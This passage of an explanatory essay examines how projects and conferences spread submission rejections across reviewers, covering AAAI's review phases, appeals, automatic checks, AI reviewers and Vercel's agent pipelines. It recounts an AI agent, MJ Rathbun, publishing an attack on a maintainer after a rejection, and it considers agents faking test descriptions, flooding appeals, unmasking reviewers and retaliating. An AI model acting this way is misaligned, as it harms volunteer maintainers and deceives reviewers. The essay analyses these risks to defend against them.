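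A group can have time to decide on a rule together even when it doesn't have time to decide on every submission. If three people each spend two hours agreeing on a limit, they use six reviewer hours, as much as four ordinary decisions in the earlier example. They can then use the limit to refuse any number of submissions, and all three can defend it as their own.

Exceptions to these limits return decisions to individuals. Someone decides who goes on GitHub's list of trusted contributors, who gets a fee waiver and whom to vouch for. An agent that is automatically refused can look up the active maintainers and ask one of them for an exception. That person's answer will carry their name unless the group answers together.

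## Group procedures that use less reviewer time

A group can answer together without every member reading every submission. Different people can read the submission, make the decision, and sign the reply, if anyone signs it. For example, one maintainer might read a pull request, a second might agree to close it, and the project's bot account might post the reply. Reading takes up most of the reviewers' time, so a group saves the most time by having fewer people read each submission.

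### Fewer readings per decision

The table uses the earlier project with 20 submissions a week, half an hour per reading and 20 reviewer hours. It assumes that each reader independently rejects 90 per cent of submissions.

| Rule | Readings per submission | Hours per week | Load | Rejections by one person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers every time | 3 | 30 | 150% | None |
| Two readers, and a third only if they disagree | 2.18 | 21.8 | 109% | None |
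| One can reject, two must accept | 1.1 | 11 | 55% | 91% |
| One reader, unsigned team decision | 1 | 10 | 50% | All |

When two people read first, they both reject 81 per cent of submissions and both accept 1 per cent. A third person reads the 18 per cent on which they disagree, so each submission gets 2.18 readings on average. The result is always the same as a majority vote of three.

The average number of readings per submission is two plus the share of cases in which the first two readers disagree. Readers will probably disagree less often about obvious slop and more often about decent work. But at 20 submissions a week, two readings each take all 20 hours even if nobody disagrees, so the rule works only if something else shortens the queue first. If automatic checks removed six of the 20, the other 14 would take about 16 hours at a disagreement rate of 25 to 30 per cent, a load of about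 80 per cent. At least two people would have agreed on every rejection not made automatically.

Letting one reader reject but requiring two to accept takes about half as long as calling a third reader when needed, but nine in ten rejections are then one reader's decision alone. Open-source projects can easily end up with this rule because GitHub lets them require a set number of approvals before a merge, while a single maintainer can close a pull request.

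Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* describes how two engineers approved a fix that the security company's AI agents wrote for its internal code. The engineer on call marked the fix ready at 12:38 and approved it two minutes later. A second engineer approved it at 13:34, and it merged within a minute. Waiting for the second approval took 54 of the 57 minutes, although reading the small change presumably took far less. The company says that every change needs a person's approval, so two approvals may not be required. Because the code is internal, its engineers also don't have to turn away submissions from strangers.

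### Two reviewers before a rejection

AAAI, a large AI conference, uses the nearest real procedure to calling a third reader only when needed. In 2023, it began with two reviewers per paper. It added at least two more if either of the first two rated the paper a weak accept or better, if a review was missing, or if a senior committee member intervened to keep the paper in review. Otherwise it rejected the paper. Papers that both reviewers liked also got more reviews, so the procedure saved reviewer time only on papers rejected at this first stage.

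If each reviewer independently dislikes 80 per cent of papers, 64 per cent of papers get two negative reviews and are reviewed no further, and the average paper gets 2.7 reviews instead of four. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) explains that a paper with two confident, negative reviews has very little chance of acceptance at a selective conference. Reviewers also read more carefully than a senior member skimming a paper, so AAAI could reject a larger share early than conferences that relied on summary rejections.

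The procedure's drawbacks, according to the same paper, are that organisers have to chase reviewers twice and that authors rejected in the first phase can't answer reviews they consider wrong.

For 2026, AAAI assigned three reviewers in the first phase to each of 22,495 papers, and added others later as needed. For 2027, AAAI says in its description of the review process that every paper gets three reviewers at the start, but in its call for papers it promises two reviews and an AI-generated one that carries no decision. The organisers may be assigning a spare reviewer in case one doesn't submit a review. Reviewers who join in the second phase can't see the earlier reviews until they have submitted their own, which helps keep their judgements independent.

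Despite its heavy load, AAAI kept several people involved in rejections and still spent less time on weak papers, but it also needed many more people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference had over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Few volunteer software projects could recruit on that scale.

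### Many short readings

A group can also save time by reading less of each submission. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference in which an AI check first removes a fifth of the papers. Submitters then rank short summaries of each other's remaining papers, ten at a time, and only the top 300 of every 1,000 submissions get three full reviews.

Twenty people rank each summary, at an assumed six minutes each, so all twenty can share in a rejection in the two reviewer hours that one full review takes. In total, the procedure needs 3.4 reviewer hours per submission instead of six. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, it also accepts 95.5 per cent of papers that are in the top 10 per cent but not the top 3, compared with 74 per cent under the present system.

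These results depend on the assumption that placing a summary in a ranking is about as accurate as writing a full review, which nobody has measured. Some encouraging evidence comes from ALMA, a radio observatory where applicants for telescope time rank each other's short proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings showed the same broad patterns as those of expert panels. However, ALMA began hiding applicants' names when it introduced this ranking system, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

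Summaries work better for papers than for code, where a dangerous flaw may be in a single line. Authors whose submissions don't reach the final stage get no written review, which would make a rejection harder to learn from and perhaps harder to accept.

Organisers can avoid a shortage of reviewers by requiring authors to supply a reviewer with each submission. CHI 2027, a conference on human–computer interaction, already requires authors to contribute four completed reviews per paper, and desk-rejects the paper if a reviewer they named doesn't deliver. In principle, reviewer hours then grow with submissions. But someone who uses an AI agent to write papers can have it write the reviews too, so the requirement works only if organisers can recognise worthless reviews.

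### Taking turns

Rotation spreads the risk of attack among reviewers without changing the number of readings. In the earlier exposure calculation, a regular screener could expect 0.086 attacks a year. If five people shared all the rejections equally, each could expect 0.02.

At Abnormal, the engineer on call approved the fix first, and on-call duty normally rotates weekly. There seems to be no published account of an open-source project or journal that rotates who issues rejections to protect its members. Practitioners in Afroz and colleagues' survey thought sharing the sorting among more people was the least likely response.

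Rotating reviewers works better for first screening than for full review. Only one or two people may know each part of the code, but a newcomer to the rota who can't judge the code can still check whether a submission follows the rules. The project should keep the rota private, because an attacker could use a published one to find out whom to pressure that week.

### Group review only on appeal

A project could also let one person reject submissions and have the group review a rejection only when the submitter objects. In the earlier screening example, one person removes 14 of 20 weekly submissions and three people read the other six, which takes ten of the 20 available hours. Each appeal to three readers adds 1.5 hours. If submitters appeal 4.1 per cent of the screener's rejections, the rate at which authors protested in Raskin and colleagues' sample, the total rises only to 10.9 hours.

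This procedure reserves group time for the rejections most likely to cause trouble, because three people respond only when a contributor doesn't accept the screener's answer. But it doesn't hide the screener's identity, and the appeal may come too late. MJ Rathbun had included appealing to other maintainers on its list, but published its attack first, apparently within about half an hour of the rejection. A closing message that explains how to appeal might lead some contributors to do that first, but nobody has tested this.

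The protest rate is also a poor guide to how many would file a formal appeal, particularly among AI agents, which can write one with almost no effort. If agents appeal half of the 14 rejections, the seven appeals take 10.5 hours, the total reaches 20.5, and the backlog grows without limit. The group can handle at most 6.7 appeals a week, and waits would become long well before appeals reached that rate.

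Several limits could prevent this:

- **A second reader first.** One other person reads each appeal, and a third joins only if that person disagrees with the screener. Seven appeals then take 3.5 hours plus half an hour for each disagreement. The total is between 13.5 and 17 hours, and every rejection that stands after an appeal has at least two people behind it.
- **A weekly maximum.** With three appeals a week chosen by lot, the total can't exceed 14.5 hours. But if agents file most of the appeals, they also take most of the places, and an honest contributor among seven appellants has only a 43 per cent chance of a hearing.
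- **One appeal, with new evidence.** The submitter has to point to a specific mistake, such as a test that fails without the proposed change. This prevents disputes like the one in which curl's lead developer had to explain the same decision three times.
- **A sponsor.** Wikipedia's procedure for presumptive removal lets any editor stop a deletion, but only by taking responsibility for the text. A project could likewise hear an appeal only if an established contributor supports it, though newcomers may not know anyone to ask.

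Some conferences rule out appeals for certain rejections. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) quotes the conference's policy that summary rejections of papers also under review elsewhere "are final". This uses no reviewer time but leaves mistakes uncorrected.

The maintainers of Next.js, a popular web framework developed by the cloud company Vercel, have made appealing easy instead. When a maintainer closes an eligible issue, an automatic comment explains how to have it reopened (Hernanz, 2026, *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*). Hernanz concludes from the number of reopened issues that the team got most decisions right. That may be too optimistic, since people who have moved on to other software won't return to correct a mistake. Reopening an issue also doesn't involve a hearing before a group. No project or journal appears to have published results from the full procedure,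 in which one person rejects submissions and several people hear every appeal.

### Automatic checks with fixed rules

A program can reject a pull request that doesn't use the required template, breaks the build or includes no proof of testing. These checks take no reviewer time once they are running, and they apply equally to every submitter. The submitter can see what is wrong, fix it and try again, so there is less reason to appeal or to blame a particular maintainer.

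AI agents can learn to pass these checks. An agent will fill in a template more reliably than most people, and it can invent a description of tests it never ran. A build on the project's own computers is harder to fake, but it shows only that the code works, not that anyone wants it. The first version of MJ Rathbun's code failed Matplotlib's tests. The second version passed, and Shambaugh still had to reject it himself.

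A fixed rule can also rely on the wrong measure. In January 2025, Next.js began automatically closing issues after two years without activity, and it later shortened the period to 18 months. This helped cut the backlog from 3,109 to 2,244 by August 2026, but Hernanz writes that it also closed reports the team should have kept. An old report may describe a real bug that nobody has looked at again.

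CHI 2027 avoids some of these mistakes by having a program flag papers for possible desk rejection and senior committee members decide whether to reject them. This saves less time than automatic rejection, but people have to examine only the flagged papers at this stage. The committee then checks the remaining papers for those with a realistic chance of acceptance.

Submitters can do some of the work as well. Astro, another web framework, has a bot that tries to reproduce each reported bug and suggests a fix. MacManus quotes Astro's creator, Fred Schott, as saying that the bot gets the submitter to verify the fix before the maintainers look at it. A careless submitter may confirm whatever the bot proposes, but maintainers no longer spend time on reports from submitters who never reply.

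### AI reviewers

Fixed checks can't judge whether an argument is sound or a change is useful. AI reviewers try to, and the most detailed evidence on their quality comes from reviews of scientific papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected the human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms, so the study compared more than whether the reviewers reached the same verdict.

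Scientists rated 60 per cent of the criticisms from a single AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human had, and most of these were correct. However, AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best humans. Their mistakes included requirements that a field doesn't normally impose and, sometimes, claims that a paper lacked something it contained.

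On average, one AI reviewer raised 27.1 per cent of the points a human reviewer had made, compared with 25.8 per cent for another human. Replacing one of several human reviewers with an AI system might therefore lose little variety in the points raised.

Replacing all of them is a different matter. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another and counted how many pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. Two AI reviewers matched in 21.0 per cent of pairs and two humans in 3.1 per cent. (Their detailed analysis gives 20.9 and 3.4 per cent.)

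This sevenfold difference is partly due to length. The researchers limited AI reviews to five criticisms, and these reviews averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Two AI reviews of average length have about 18 possible pairs of criticisms, and 21 per cent of those is nearly four matches. Two human reviews have 77 pairs and between two and three matches. So two AI reviewers seem to share most of their points and two humans roughly a quarter of theirs, which is still a large gap but smaller than sevenfold.

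Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one would expect. One AI reviewer found 26.9 per cent of the criticisms human reviewers made, and three together found 46.3 per cent. If each had an independent 26.9 per cent chance of finding any given criticism, three would have found 61 per cent. Some of that shortfall would occur even with independent reviewers, because some problems are easier to spot than others.

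If three AI reviewers reject a paper for the same reason, they may all have made the same mistake, and a majority vote can't correct it. This agrees with the earlier finding that AI voters' errors are correlated. Someone with an AI agent can also test a submission on publicly available models and revise it until those models approve it, which would probably improve its chances with every similar model on the panel. Several AI reviewers can help find different kinds of problems, but they shouldn't count as an independent committee.

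Newer models are not certain to be better. On a test that Kim and colleagues built from the same material, GPT-5.4 recovered fewer of the best human criticisms than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.7 recovered about as many as Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used an AI model to identify matching criticisms, but its results matched human judgements in 93 per cent of the cases they checked.

Boos proposes that journals have three AI systems score each paper. If the author has consented, two low scores on the same criterion are enough to send the paper back without any person seeing it. Boos argues that requiring two low scores prevents one model's random error from deciding the outcome, but this does not protect against errors the models share. The proposal is untested. In the closest study that Boos cites, the best of five open models put only 35 per cent of transplantation manuscripts in the right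 quality quartile, compared with the 25 per cent that guessing would achieve if the quartiles were equally common.

Under this procedure a rejected author would have no reviewer to attack. But Boos reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, forbids editors and reviewers to use generative AI for review reports or publication decisions. He argues that screening is a separate step, but that seems doubtful when screening can end in rejection.

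AI reviews don't automatically save reviewer time either. AAAI-26 generated one for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper, but used them alongside human reviews. In a voluntary survey, 53.9 per cent of respondents found them useful. About half of the responding committee members thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and Biswas and colleagues found that only 13.8 per cent had changed their evaluation because of it. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers who used ChatGPT found it easier to express their judgements but took no less time overall, because they had to check what it wrote.

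### Vercel's agents

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, shows how a software project can use AI agents for much of the preparation while people keep the final decision. By late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Grammel and Dodds (2026), in *Building a software factory for AI SDK*, describe how the company responded with a set of agents that each do one task:

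1. One agent classifies each issue or pull request.
2. Others reproduce reported bugs, or check that a requested feature is really missing and write a specification for it.
3. Another writes the fix or feature and tests it.
4. A review agent assesses the risks of the change.
5. A person reads the evidence and the code, and decides whether to merge it.

Each agent runs in an isolated environment with access only to what its task requires, because an attacker could hide instructions in any issue or pull request. The depth of human review depends on the risk, from a quick look at a documentation fix to a thorough review of a new programming interface.

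Open issues fell from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August (17 per cent), and open bugs fell by about a quarter. Agents closed over 75 per cent of the issues closed in July. These figures come from Vercel, which sells the services the system runs on. Grammel and Dodds don't say how many hours the maintainers saved. They also publish no later count of open pull requests, so it isn't clear whether that backlog, which most needs human review, has shrunk.

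The agents could even add to the review work. They wrote between 25 and 35 per cent of the pull requests merged each week, and somebody had to review them all. One feature request led to three pull requests, one for the current version and two for older versions. The agents prepared all three, but a single named person, Grammel, still reviewed them and decided to merge them.

Vercel's other project, Next.js, has better figures on a backlog, though for issues and not pull requests. An agent spent an average of half an hour investigating each open issue and reported whether the team could close it. Maintainers read the evidence before deciding. In about three and a half weeks they cut the backlog from 2,244 issues to below 1,000, even though 218 new ones arrived. More than a third of the 1,462 closed issues described bugs that someone had already fixed. Checking the agent's 2,244 results would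 take maintainers about 187 hours at five minutes each, compared with more than 1,100 hours if they spent half an hour investigating each issue themselves.

Next.js has since begun to close up to 25 of the clearest cases a week without a maintainer. If the agent is confident enough that an issue can be closed, a second agent looks for reasons to keep it open. If both recommend closure, a program posts the explanation and closes the issue. Giving the second agent the opposite task may catch some mistakes, but if both agents misunderstand the same code, their agreement is weak evidence that closing the issue is right. Hernanz doesn't say how often they disagree. People still review every change to the code.

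### Decisions without a name

These automatic closures are also the clearest example of unsigned decisions in practice. The agents read the submissions and decide under rules the maintainers set, and a bot account posts the result. No project seems to have published a policy under which one person decides on each submission and the answer goes out in the team's name. Individual maintainers may do this informally, but an outsider would have trouble telling.

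Unsigned decisions require no additional reading, but they make reviewers less accountable. A project can limit this problem by giving reasons and privately recording who decided. Someone else can then answer complaints and notice if one maintainer makes unusually many mistakes. But private records can leak, as happened at ICLR.

Public records may be enough to identify the person anyway. If a maintainer triggers a bot by adding a label or writing a comment, GitHub shows who did it. Even if the trigger is private, an agent can compare the time of the closure with the maintainers' other public activity. Shambaugh similarly used an activity log to show that software had been running MJ Rathbun's account. In a project with two active maintainers, an attacker who guesses will be right half the time.

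An AI agent that can't identify who rejected its submission may attack the project instead. It could publish false claims about the software's security, flood the issue tracker or write about the project's well-known founder. There is no well-documented case of an agent doing this after an unsigned rejection, but there have been very few cases of retaliation of any kind. A company such as Vercel has staff who can respond, while in a volunteer project the work would probably fall to the maintainers whom the unsigned decision was meant to protect, leaving them less time to review submissions.
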